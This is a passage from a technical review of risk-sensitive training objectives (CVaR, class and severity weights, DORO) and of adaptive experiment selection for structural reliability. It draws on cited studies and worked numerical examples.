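Vitt and colleagues avoid this by measuring each class separately. The loss of an example is how far it lies on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, or zero if it is on the correct side. They then minimise a weighted sum of the measures for the classes:

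$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i w_i\,\rho_i[Z_i(\theta)]$$

Here $Z_i$ is the loss in class $i$, $\rho_i$ is the risk measure for that class, and $w_i$ is its weight. For an alarm, $\rho_i$ could be the mean for ordinary situations and CVaR for dangerous ones.

Suppose two detectors are compared with equal weights on the ordinary and dangerous classes. The first has an average loss of 1 on ordinary situations. On dangerous ones, its loss is 5 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average is also 1. The second has an average loss of 2 on ordinary situations and a loss of 2 on every dangerous one. The first is better on average, with a score of 1 against 2. If CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ replaces the average for the dangerous class, the first scores (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and the second still scores 2, so the second is better. A larger class weight would not have reversed the ranking, because the first detector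 has the lower average loss in both classes. It would have given more weight to every dangerous example, whereas CVaR emphasises the ones each detector handles worst.

Vitt and colleagues call a classifier Pareto-optimal if no other classifier of the same type has a lower value for one class without a higher value for another. They show that designers can find the Pareto-optimal linear classifiers by varying the weights $w_i$. Designers still have to decide how much performance in ordinary situations to give up for better performance in dangerous ones.

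That choice becomes harder with many classes. Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fair Multi-Class Classification*, therefore apply a second risk measure to the class values, such as the mean plus the upper semideviation. Suppose three equally important classes have values of 2, 2 and 8. Their mean is 4 and their upper semideviation is 4/3, so the combined value is about 5.3. Three classes with values of 4 each have a combined value of 4. The method penalises a classifier that performs well on most classes but badly on one, without needing a separate weight for each class.

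Dentcheva and Tian report that their classifiers outperformed one trained on average error when the training data were unreliable, and that the advantage grew with the number of classes. A wrong label often produces a large loss and therefore gains weight in this kind of training. The semideviation they use within each class limits that gain, because it can at most double an example's usual weight, whereas CVaR at $\alpha = 0.99$ can multiply it by 100.

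## Does reweighting change what a large neural network learns?

Severity weights and CVaR both make some training examples count for more than others, but this doesn't always change the resulting model. If every error has the same loss, minimising CVaR is the same as minimising the number of errors. A network large enough to fit every training example can make nearly the same predictions whatever the weights. And if some of the labels are wrong, emphasising the highest losses can make the model worse. Each problem has remedies, but they often require extra tuning or more data.

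### When every error costs the same

Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and the model's error rate is $e$. If all the errors fit into the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of cases, the average loss in that tail is $e/(1-\alpha)$. If they don't fit, the tail consists entirely of errors and its average is 1. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{e}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

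At $\alpha = 0.9$, a model with an error rate of 4% has a CVaR of 0.4, and a model with an error rate of 6% has a CVaR of 0.6. A model with fewer errors never has a higher CVaR, so minimising the error rate also minimises CVaR. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for a broad family of distributionally robust objectives, and *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof for CVaR. At the stricter $\alpha = 0.99$, CVaR no longer distinguishes the two models, because both have a CVaR of 1. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that all models tie once their error rates all exceed the tail fraction.

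The equivalence doesn't apply to the log loss, which also depends on how confident a wrong prediction is. This fits the results of Curi and colleagues, whose CVaR-trained classifiers had a lower tail loss but made about as many mistakes.

It also fails when errors differ in severity, though CVaR may not be the reason. The table compares three models on 1,000 cases, with a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed danger.

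| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 36 | 59 | 500 |
| Missed dangers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate | 4% | 6% | 50.1% |
| Average loss | 0.436 | 0.159 | 0.600 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 4.36 | 1.59 | 1.99 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 40.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

The severity weights alone make B better than A even though B makes more errors, and using CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ doesn't change this comparison. All the errors of both models fit into the worst 10% of cases, so their CVaR is ten times their average loss. CVaR makes a difference only for C, whose false alarms don't all fit into that 10%. C is worse than A on average loss but better on CVaR, and at $\alpha = 0.99$ it ties with B despite raising 441 more false alarms.

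Another way to avoid the equivalence is to choose at random among several models for each prediction. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models, each wrong in 10% of cases, with no two wrong in the same case. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.9$. With a random choice, the probability of an error is 20% in half of the cases and zero in the others, so the CVaR of the expected loss is 0.2.

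This is useful for fairness, because nobody is certain to get a wrong answer. It does less for safety, since the system still gets 10% of cases wrong on average. In this example, a majority vote would be far better, because at least four of the five models are right in every case.

### Why a perfect fit cancels the weights

Weights matter when a model can get one training example right only by getting another wrong, but a network with more parameters than training examples can usually get them all right.

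Suppose the training data for a pressure alarm consist of an ordinary reading of 40 bar and a dangerous one of 60 bar. The model gives a reading $x$ a probability of danger of

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the boundary at which the probability is 0.5 and $k$ is how steeply the probability rises there. If the dangerous example has a weight of $w$, the boundary that minimises the log loss for a given steepness is approximately

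$$b = 50 - \frac{\ln w}{2k}$$

With $w = 99$ and $k = 1$, the boundary is at 47.7 bar, so the alarm is more cautious than with equal weights. But both examples are already on the correct side, so training can always reduce the loss further by making the curve steeper. This makes the model more confident and reduces the effect of the weight. The best boundary is 49.8 bar at $k = 10$ and 49.98 bar at $k = 100$.

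With many examples and inputs, the boundary of a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses this mathematically. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains intuitively that giving an example a weight of 99 is equivalent to including 99 copies of it, and copies don't change which example is nearest.

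A similar result holds for models that predict numbers. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) consider linear models with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Each training step can change the parameters only by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, training can reach exactly one set of parameters that fits every example. Reweighting the examples changes the path to that solution but not the solution itself, even if the weights vary during training, as they do with CVaR. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and training on the worst group all converged to the same parameters.

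Zhai and colleagues extend the result to extremely wide neural networks, but they acknowledge that it may not hold for ordinary ones. The result also assumes very long training. Their proofs for classification require every example to keep some weight, but exact CVaR training gives no weight to examples outside the tail.

### How long the weights last in practice

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR images, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network classified as dogs had no clear relation to them. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models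 that had the same weights but different random starting points. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which reduces random variation. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments on a small scale and reached a similar conclusion.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) helps to explain the early effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a network on 100 images each of two digits and 10 images each of two others. With equal weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights that compensated for rarity, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, learning to distinguish rare classes takes longer by a factor of roughly the square root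 of the imbalance, so about three times as long when the common classes have ten times as many examples. Weights can remove this delay, but training ends at the same solution with or without them.

How much this matters for a pretrained model depends on how long it is fine-tuned, or trained further. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The models with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four, so weights can still have a considerable effect in ordinary fine-tuning. In the recent air traffic study by Chang and colleagues, for example, a weighted loss did change the results of a much larger language model.

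### Stopping the network from fitting everything

One remedy is to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so that it has to make trade-offs again. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this with an objective that minimises the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L_i(\theta)$$

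Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Unlike CVaR, this objective requires designers to define the groups in advance and label every training example with its group.

In one task, a pretrained network had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified every training photo correctly, including those 56, but on test photos it was right about 97.3% overall and only 60.0% in the worst group.

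On a second task, recognising blond hair in celebrity portraits, the worst-group objective helped when combined with a stronger penalty on large parameters, known as an L2 penalty, but neither change helped alone. With the standard penalty, ordinary and worst-group training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty 1,000 times as strong, ordinary training fell to 37.8%, while worst-group training rose to 86.7%. For the birds, however, the worst-group objective raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even with the standard penalty, so a perfect fit to the training data doesn't always cancel the objective's effect completely.

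The next table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, after a broader search for the best penalty and stopping time. The third task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Ordinary training | Rare groups weighted up | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
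| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Simple weights achieved most of the improvement on the images but none on the sentences, where they seem to have overemphasised the rare group at the expense of others. On the sentence task, which used BERT, stopping training early helped but a stronger penalty didn't.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the bird data, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

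Zhai and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks, a penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. They also cite comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ordinary training, even with early stopping. Byrd and Lipton make the more basic objection that the effect of a weight now depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. A weight of 99 may correctly describe the relative harm of a missed danger but still influence the network far too little, or too much. Designers have to use separate data, with enough of the rare, dangerous cases, to check the weight's effect.

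### A loss that keeps the weights alive

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the log loss, which falls exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly. If $z$ is the model's score for the correct class, the new loss for $z \ge 1$ is, in its simplest form,

$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{z^a}$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. For the pressure alarm with $a = 1$ and $w = 99$, the best boundary is at 41.8 bar. Making the curve steeper divides both losses by the same factor, so the boundary stays there.

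The training data contain no readings between 40 and 60 bar, so they can't be used to tell whether a boundary at 41.8 bar is better than one at 50. If dangerous readings never occur below 55 bar, the lower boundary only adds false alarms.

Wang and colleagues tested the new loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats in the training data, and on a small sample of the celebrity portraits. They continued training after the networks had classified every training example correctly. With reweighting, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9% more accurate on balanced test data than those trained with the log loss. Stopping training early improved accuracy with both losses. The new loss kept a clear advantage on the cats and dogs, but the gap was smaller on the portraits.

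The best weights were larger than the imbalance itself. For one idealised case, Wang and colleagues prove good performance with a weight near the cube of the imbalance, which would be 1,000 instead of 10 for the cats and dogs. In their experiments, they used smaller powers to keep training stable. The new loss performed about as well as other carefully tuned methods for imbalanced data. Discarding examples from the larger classes was also competitive.

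### New examples instead of heavier weights

If the final solution depends on where the training examples lie, adding new examples can change it even when reweighting the existing ones can't. In the pressure example, adding a hundred copies of the reading at 60 bar leaves the final boundary at 50 bar, but adding one new dangerous reading at 52 bar moves it to 46 bar.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, changing the data also had more effect than changing the loss weights. When they removed many of the training images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. Corso and colleagues likewise found that risk-driven data helped far more than a risk term in the loss.

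Discarding ordinary cases is cheaper than collecting dangerous ones, but it loses information about what causes false alarms. Another option, suggested by Zhai and colleagues, is to get better starting parameters by pretraining on large data sets. In their theory, the starting parameters affect the final solution even though the weights on the training examples don't.

### Wrong labels in the tail

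Training on the highest losses also emphasises errors in the data. If 1% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up 10% of the tail at $\alpha = 0.9$ and the whole tail at $\alpha = 0.99$.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *DORO* with 5,049 records used to predict whether offenders would reoffend. Training on CVaR gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ordinary training. When they removed 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, CVaR training became stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became slightly worse, but CVaR training became much worse.

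Their method, DORO, drops the highest fraction $\epsilon$ of the losses in each batch and computes CVaR from the rest. For the ten losses in the previous section, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ is 15. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, DORO drops the loss of 20, and the CVaR of the other nine is about 6.9.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group. The second task is recognising blond hair and the third is detecting toxic online comments.

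| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Hair colour | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO's training algorithm doesn't use group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the best settings and the best model from each run, and found no satisfactory way to choose without the labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO because nobody has proved that its algorithm converges, and because its data filtering can fail even at estimating a simple average.

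The more serious problem for safety is that DORO may discard real hazards. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% probability of danger to two cases labelled dangerous. One was an ordinary situation with a wrong label, and the other was a real hazard of a kind the model has not learned to recognise. Both have a log loss of 6.9, so no rule based on the loss alone can keep the real hazard and drop the mislabelled one.

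Among the portraits, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO dropped 0.5% of each batch, and it fell when DORO dropped too much. If the smallest group had the highest losses, dropping 1% could remove it from training entirely. DORO's theoretical guarantees don't rule this out, because they hold only if the tail of genuine losses is not too heavy, and the error they allow grows as that tail gets heavier.

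In a safety-critical system, it seems better to investigate the cases with the highest losses than to drop them automatically. In a data set of 10,000 situations, the top 0.5% is only 50 cases. Engineers could check these against maintenance records, a second sensor or a simulation, then correct the wrong labels and keep the real hazards.

### When a weighted objective can be expected to matter

Weights are most likely to help when errors differ greatly in severity, the labels of the high-loss cases are reliable, and the model can't fit all the training data or training stops before it does. Small models often meet the last condition. So does a large pretrained network if designers keep most of it fixed and retrain only the final layer on enough examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights in this setting.

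Designers can check this condition before choosing a method. If an equally weighted model has a high loss on dangerous examples in its own training data, heavier weights may reduce it. If that loss is close to zero but the loss on new dangerous examples is high, weights alone will probably do little, and the designer needs a stronger penalty, earlier stopping or more data. Designers can also train the model several times with weights and several times without. If predictions differ no more between the two versions than between runs of the same version, the weights have had no real effect.

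Some surrogate models fail the condition by design. The kind of emulator that Agrell and colleagues recommend reproduces every simulation run exactly, so once its other settings are fixed, weighting some runs more heavily cannot change its predictions. Engineers can instead make it more accurate near dangerous conditions by adding simulation runs there.

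## How can a risk measure choose the next experiment?

Engineers can use a surrogate model to choose the next simulation or test by estimating which one would do most to prevent a harmful mistake. These methods often estimate a failure probability from tens or hundreds of runs instead of many thousands. They can still miss a dangerous region if the surrogate wrongly predicts that it is safe.

### Why fixed plans waste runs

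Structural engineers describe a system by a performance function $g(x)$, which is positive if the system survives the conditions $x$ and zero or negative if it fails. For a beam, $g$ could be the load it can carry minus the load on it. The failure boundary is where $g(x) = 0$, and the failure probability is

$$P_f = P(g(X) \le 0)$$

The simplest way to estimate $P_f$ is to draw conditions at random, simulate each one and count the failures. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, show that this method needs about $10^{m+2}$ runs to estimate a probability of $10^{-m}$ with a standard error of a tenth of its value. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, that is a million runs, or 114 years of computing if each run takes an hour. About 999,900 of those runs would show only that the system survives.

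A fixed plan with fewer, evenly spread runs takes less work, but it puts most of them where prediction errors matter little. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, point out that only the sign of $g$ matters for the failure probability. Predicting a margin of 50 when the truth is 80 doesn't affect the estimate, but predicting 0.5 when the truth is −0.5 counts a failure as a success. Runs are therefore most useful near the boundary $g = 0$, but engineers don't know where it is until they have done some of them.

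Adaptive methods deal with this by alternating between running and learning:

1. Run the simulation at a small number of well-spread inputs, typically a few tens.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, with mean prediction $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, to the results.
3. Estimate the failure probability by evaluating this surrogate under a very large number of random conditions, which takes little time.
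4. Stop if the estimate is good enough.
5. Otherwise, score a set of candidate inputs with an acquisition function, run the simulation at the best one, and go back to step 2.

### DNV GL's demonstration

In their 2018 position paper, Agrell and colleagues showed several ways of choosing runs on a curved response surface with two inputs. They began by changing one input at a time, a common engineering practice. Their 15 points happened to lie in rows along which the response hardly changed. The Gaussian process passed through every point but approximated the surface between them poorly.

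Changing one input at a time becomes a worse way to test a model as the number of inputs grows, because it never tests unusual combinations. If each input varies separately around a central value, all the test points lie inside a ball that touches the sides of the box of possible inputs. The ball fills 79% of the box with two inputs and only 0.25% with ten.

Latin hypercube sampling avoids the rows by dividing the range of each input into as many intervals as there are runs and using each interval exactly once, in random combinations. In the demonstration, this gave a clearly better surrogate. But the plan is still fixed, so the engineers can't change it if they find something unexpected in the first few runs.

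Agrell and colleagues then started with five Latin hypercube points and chose the others adaptively. With MacKay's criterion, they ran the input where the surrogate's standard deviation was largest. After 15 runs, most of the added points were at the edges of the input space, where the surrogate had to extrapolate. With Cohn's criterion, they ran the input that would most reduce the uncertainty over the whole space. This also added points in the interior, presumably because a run at the edge has neighbours on only one side and so gives less information about the rest of the space.

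Testing at the edges of the input range can be valuable. In 1997, a Swedish magazine found that the new Mercedes-Benz A-Class could roll over in a sharp evasive manoeuvre at a fairly low speed. Mercedes recalled cars, stopped sales for three months and redesigned the suspension. Agrell and colleagues think MacKay's criterion would probably have found this combination of speed and turning radius during development.

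Neither criterion accounts for danger, however. The last part of the demonstration uses a modified version of a method by Ranjan and colleagues to find the contour on which the probability of failure is 1%. The calculation combines the surrogate's prediction, its uncertainty and the natural variation in the load the system can withstand. Suppose the system can withstand a mean load of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. An input where the predicted load is 70, with a standard deviation of 8, lies on the contour because the probability of failure there is about 1%. If a simulation then confirms that the load is exactly 70, the probability falls to 0.13%, and the contour moves closer to the dangerous conditions. Once engineers have located the contour, they can look for the most productive way to operate the system on the safe side of it.

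The demonstration illustrates these ideas but is not a benchmark, because it uses one function, reports no error figures, and compares criteria with different aims. The contour criterion also treats every failure alike. Agrell and colleagues argue that engineers need to measure consequences as well as uncertainty, but in the example, the only consequence is that the load exceeds the capacity.

### From uncertainty to misclassification and harm

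A widely used boundary criterion comes from AK-MCS, a method that Echard and colleagues published in 2011. The name stands for active Kriging and Monte Carlo simulation, and Kriging is another word for Gaussian process regression. With failure at zero, the score of a candidate is

$$U(x) = \frac{|\mu(x)|}{\sigma(x)}$$

$U$ is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the failure boundary. If prediction errors are normally distributed, the probability that the surrogate puts the input on the wrong side of the boundary is $\Phi(-U)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. AK-MCS next runs the candidate with the lowest $U$.

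In the following example, the surrogate predicts that the system survives at all three candidate inputs. The last three rows add how common each candidate's conditions are and how bad a failure there would be, both relative to candidate A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin $\mu$ | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $U$ | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of misclassification | 0.00003% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
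| Relative frequency | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Relative severity | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm from misclassification | 0.0000003 | 0.16 | 2.3 |

MacKay's criterion selects C because its standard deviation is the largest. AK-MCS selects B, where the surrogate is most likely to be wrong about failure. The surrogate is less likely to be wrong at C, but a failure overlooked there would occur ten times as often and do ten times as much damage. The expected harm is therefore about 14 times as high at C as at B, which makes C the better experiment for reducing harm.

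Moustapha and colleagues describe several methods that multiply the probability of misclassification by the probability density of the conditions. In the example, this product alone puts C slightly ahead, at 0.23 against 0.16. Whether to include severity as well depends on the purpose. Severity is irrelevant to estimating a failure probability, because every failure counts once. Estimating expected harm does require severity, so engineers have to put a number on the damage, as they do when they weight a loss. Similarly, Corso and colleagues generated more training images of the moments when overlooking an aircraft would matter most.

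$U$ also treats a predicted margin of −0.5 the same as one of 0.5. If the surrogate wrongly predicts failure, the structure may only be built stronger than necessary, while a wrong prediction of survival can lead to an accident. A severity factor can reflect this difference too.

### Choosing between simulations, laboratory tests and inspections

Agrell and Dahl judge each possible experiment by how much uncertainty about the failure probability would remain after it. Unlike a score for each input, this measure can be used to compare another simulation with a laboratory test or an inspection, and it accounts for how much a run would reveal about other inputs.

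Let $p(x)$ be the probability, given what the engineers know so far, that the system fails under conditions $x$. The product $p(x)(1-p(x))$ is zero if they are certain either way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if they have no idea. One of Agrell and Dahl's measures is the average of this product over the conditions that the system will meet:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\,[p(X)\,(1 - p(X))]$$

They also use the variance of the failure probability itself, which is easier to interpret but harder to compute. $H$ is never smaller than this variance, so reducing $H$ to nearly zero also makes the variance small. The next experiment $d$ is the one with the lowest value of

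$$J(d) = c(d)\;\mathbb{E}\,[H_{\text{after}} \mid d]$$

where $c(d)$ is its cost. The engineers don't know the result in advance, so they average over the results that the current model considers possible.

Suppose that conditions like B make up 1% of operation, conditions like C make up 10%, and one run would remove the uncertainty for either group. The uncertainty at B contributes 0.0013 to $H$ and the uncertainty at C contributes 0.0022. At equal cost, C is the better choice because running it would leave 0.0013 rather than 0.0022. B becomes the better choice if a run at C costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a run at B.

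An exact calculation would take far too long because it would repeat the whole estimate of the failure probability for every possible result of every experiment. Agrell and Dahl instead represent the uncertainty by a few carefully chosen cases. They also leave out conditions where the prediction is at least three standard deviations from the boundary, since one more experiment is unlikely to change the classification there.

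They tested the method on four problems. One is a standard two-input problem in which the system can fail in four directions. The table compares their results with published results for AK-MCS. The ranges extend two standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

| Method | Runs | Estimated failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,000,000 | 4.42 |
| AK-MCS | 126 | 4.42 |
| Agrell and Dahl, strict stopping rule | 65 | 4.35–4.44 |
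| Agrell and Dahl, medium stopping rule | 48 | 4.29–4.47 |
| Agrell and Dahl, loose stopping rule | 35 | 4.16–4.55 |

Part of the saving comes from stopping earlier. AK-MCS continues until $U$ is above 2 for every candidate, a criterion that Moustapha and colleagues call extremely conservative. For most engineering decisions, the answer after 35 runs would be just as useful.

Another problem has seven inputs, but only two parts of the calculation are slow. One depends on a single quantity and the other on two. Agrell and Dahl fitted a separate surrogate to each slow part, so they needed only ten runs after the initial one for each. A single surrogate for the whole system would have had to learn a function of all seven inputs.

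### The corroded pipeline

The paper's most realistic example is an offshore pipeline with a corroded patch that might burst. The engineers are uncertain about the depth of the corrosion, the pressure at which a detailed simulation would predict a burst, and how far such simulations differ from reality. They can run a simulation at a cost of 1, burst a pipe in a laboratory at a cost of 1.1, or measure the corrosion at a cost of 1.11 to 1.13, depending on the accuracy. The data are synthetic. The true depth is 30% of the wall thickness, but the engineers initially expect about 50%.

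The aim is to decide whether the failure probability is below one in 1,000. The procedure stops when its estimate is at least four standard deviations from this limit. Over 100 repetitions, it used an average of 23 simulations, 10 laboratory tests and 2 inspections before stopping.

The failure probability was still very uncertain at that point, with a standard deviation of 139% of the estimate. Continuing to 100 experiments reduced the standard deviation only to 63%. But an operator can decide without a precise figure. If the estimate is one in 10,000 with a standard deviation of 139%, adding four standard deviations gives about 6.6 in 10,000, which is still below the limit.

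The costs in this example are close together, and Agrell and Dahl warn that the procedure could get stuck if they differed much more. It needs at least one inspection to reach a conclusion, but if inspections are very expensive, it will never select one and will run simulations and laboratory tests indefinitely. This happens because the procedure multiplies each experiment's cost by the uncertainty that would remain, then selects the experiment with the lowest score. A simulation that costs 1 and removes no uncertainty has a relative score of 1. An inspection that costs 2 and removes 40% of the uncertainty has a score of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the procedure selects the useless simulation.

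Agrell and Dahl say the product is only one way to combine cost and uncertainty. Dividing the expected reduction by the cost would at least rule out useless simulations. Planning several experiments ahead would be more thorough, but the number of plans grows very quickly.

### Is variance the right measure of risk?

Agrell and Dahl's method chooses experiments to minimise the variance of the failure probability, which treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. They acknowledge that underestimating the failure probability is much worse, and suggest developing criteria based on other risk measures.

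They also suggest trying Rockafellar and Royset's buffered failure probability, which is closely related to CVaR. It is the fraction of cases, counting from the worst, whose average margin is zero. Suppose that one of 100 equally likely cases fails with a margin of −4, and the next worst have margins of 1, 1 and 2. The ordinary failure probability is 1%, but the buffered failure probability is 4% because the worst four cases have an average margin of zero. If the failed case had a margin of −40, the ordinary probability would still be 1%, but the buffered one would be higher.

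DNV has continued to work on both halves of the problem. It describes one project that combines physical knowledge with active learning, in which a model chooses the experiments it learns from. In another, called RaPID, DNV plans to select simulation scenarios using "risk-aware objective functions", which is very close to the second half of the 2018 recommendation. One suggested use is offshore drilling, where better predictions could reduce the time rigs spend waiting for suitable weather. The project descriptions do not include results.

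### Searching for rare extreme responses

Designers don't always have a single failure boundary. To predict how long a ship's hull will last, for example, they need the whole distribution of the stresses on it, including the rare extremes. Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, use an approach called likelihood-weighted sampling. They give each input a "danger score" and multiply it by the variance of the prediction:

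$$w(x) = \frac{p_x(x)}{p_\mu(\mu(x))}, \qquad a(x) = w(x)\,\sigma^2(x)$$

Here $p_x(x)$ is the probability density of the conditions and $p_\mu(\mu(x))$ is the density of the predicted response. The score is high if the conditions are fairly likely but the response to them would be unusual. The table gives three made-up sea states.

| | Ordinary waves | Steep wave group | Freak combination |
|---|---|---|---|
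| Density of the conditions | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| Density of the predicted stress | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Danger score $w$ | 0.5 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Variance $\sigma^2$ | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Acquisition score $a$ | 2 | 12.5 | 0.08 |

The next run is the steep wave group. Choosing by variance alone would have ruled it out, because the surrogate's predictions are much less uncertain for it than for the others.

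This weighting arises because these methods measure error by comparing the logarithms of the estimated and true densities of the response. Overestimating a density tenfold counts the same whether the true value is 0.01 or 0.000001, so errors in the tail matter as much as errors in the middle. Nobody can calculate this error during testing, because the true density is unknown. *A generalized likelihood-weighted optimal sampling algorithm for rare-event probability quantification* (2023) explains that earlier work instead compared the densities implied by the upper and lower limits of the surrogate's predictions, which takes a lot of computation. The weighted variance is a substitute that needs less computation. According to *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020), acquisition functions of this type take about as much computation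 as ordinary ones.

An unusual response is not necessarily harmful. *Bayesian Optimization with Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling* (2020) points out that the basic score does not distinguish between abnormally large and abnormally small values. If very low stresses are as rare as very high ones, the method will use runs on both. The paper therefore also includes the predicted value in the score, so that the search favours one direction.

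Pickering and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks, because the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. They trained several networks from different random starting points and used the disagreement between them as the variance. Two networks were enough, and larger groups gave more consistent results from one experiment to the next but not better ones.

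In a simulated epidemic with two random inputs, three initial runs and 50 adaptive ones closely reproduced the distribution of infections. The method never explored one region with very many infections, because the conditions for it were so improbable. Pickering and colleagues consider this an advantage because it saves runs. That is true if the aim is to estimate the distribution, but not necessarily if it is to limit harm. An outcome that is a thousand times less likely than another but ten thousand times worse contributes ten times as much expected harm.

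They also searched for the conditions that lead to rogue waves, which are rare waves far larger than those around them. The conditions they found looked unremarkable at first but were close to becoming unstable. In the hardest version, with 20 inputs, the estimated distribution became more accurate as they added data using likelihood weighting, but less accurate when they used Latin hypercube sampling or variance alone. They attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, because those two methods add many runs that have little to do with extreme waves.

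Pickering and colleagues report that their method reduces the overall number of samples needed from 10 million to about a hundred, but they used up to 5,000 in the version with 20 inputs. They also measured accuracy for that version on 100,000 test points, whereas a reliable estimate of the true distribution would have required more than 10 million. On a third problem, the bending of a ship's hull in waves, their method learned the distribution of the loads better than Gaussian processes did, even though they had put much more effort into tuning the Gaussian processes. They caution that these results are empirical and have no robust guarantees.

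These simulations always return the same answer for the same input. But two storms with the same average wave height and period can put very different maximum loads on a structure. *Efficient Long-Term Structural Reliability Estimation with Non-Gaussian Stochastic Models* (2025), from DNV's research department, proposes an adaptive method for simulators whose results vary randomly, by an amount that depends on the conditions. The method combines this short-term variation with the long-term variation in the weather to estimate the most extreme response. The paper only speculates that the method can robustly produce more confident estimates.

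### A comparison of 39 strategies

Most papers on adaptive testing try a new method on a few problems their authors chose. Moustapha and colleagues instead built 39 strategies from interchangeable parts and tested them on 20 problems, nearly always with 15 repetitions. The problems had between 2 and 100 inputs and failure probabilities from about 3% to about one in 8 million. Each strategy could add at most 100 runs plus 10 per input.

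No strategy was best on every problem. The most reliable combination used PC-Kriging, the $U$ score and subset simulation. PC-Kriging is a Gaussian process with a polynomial for the overall trend. Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. If a quarter of the cases pass each step, ten steps lead to an event with a probability of about one in a million. The ordinary Gaussian process, the most widely used surrogate, did poorly on problems with 20 or more inputs.

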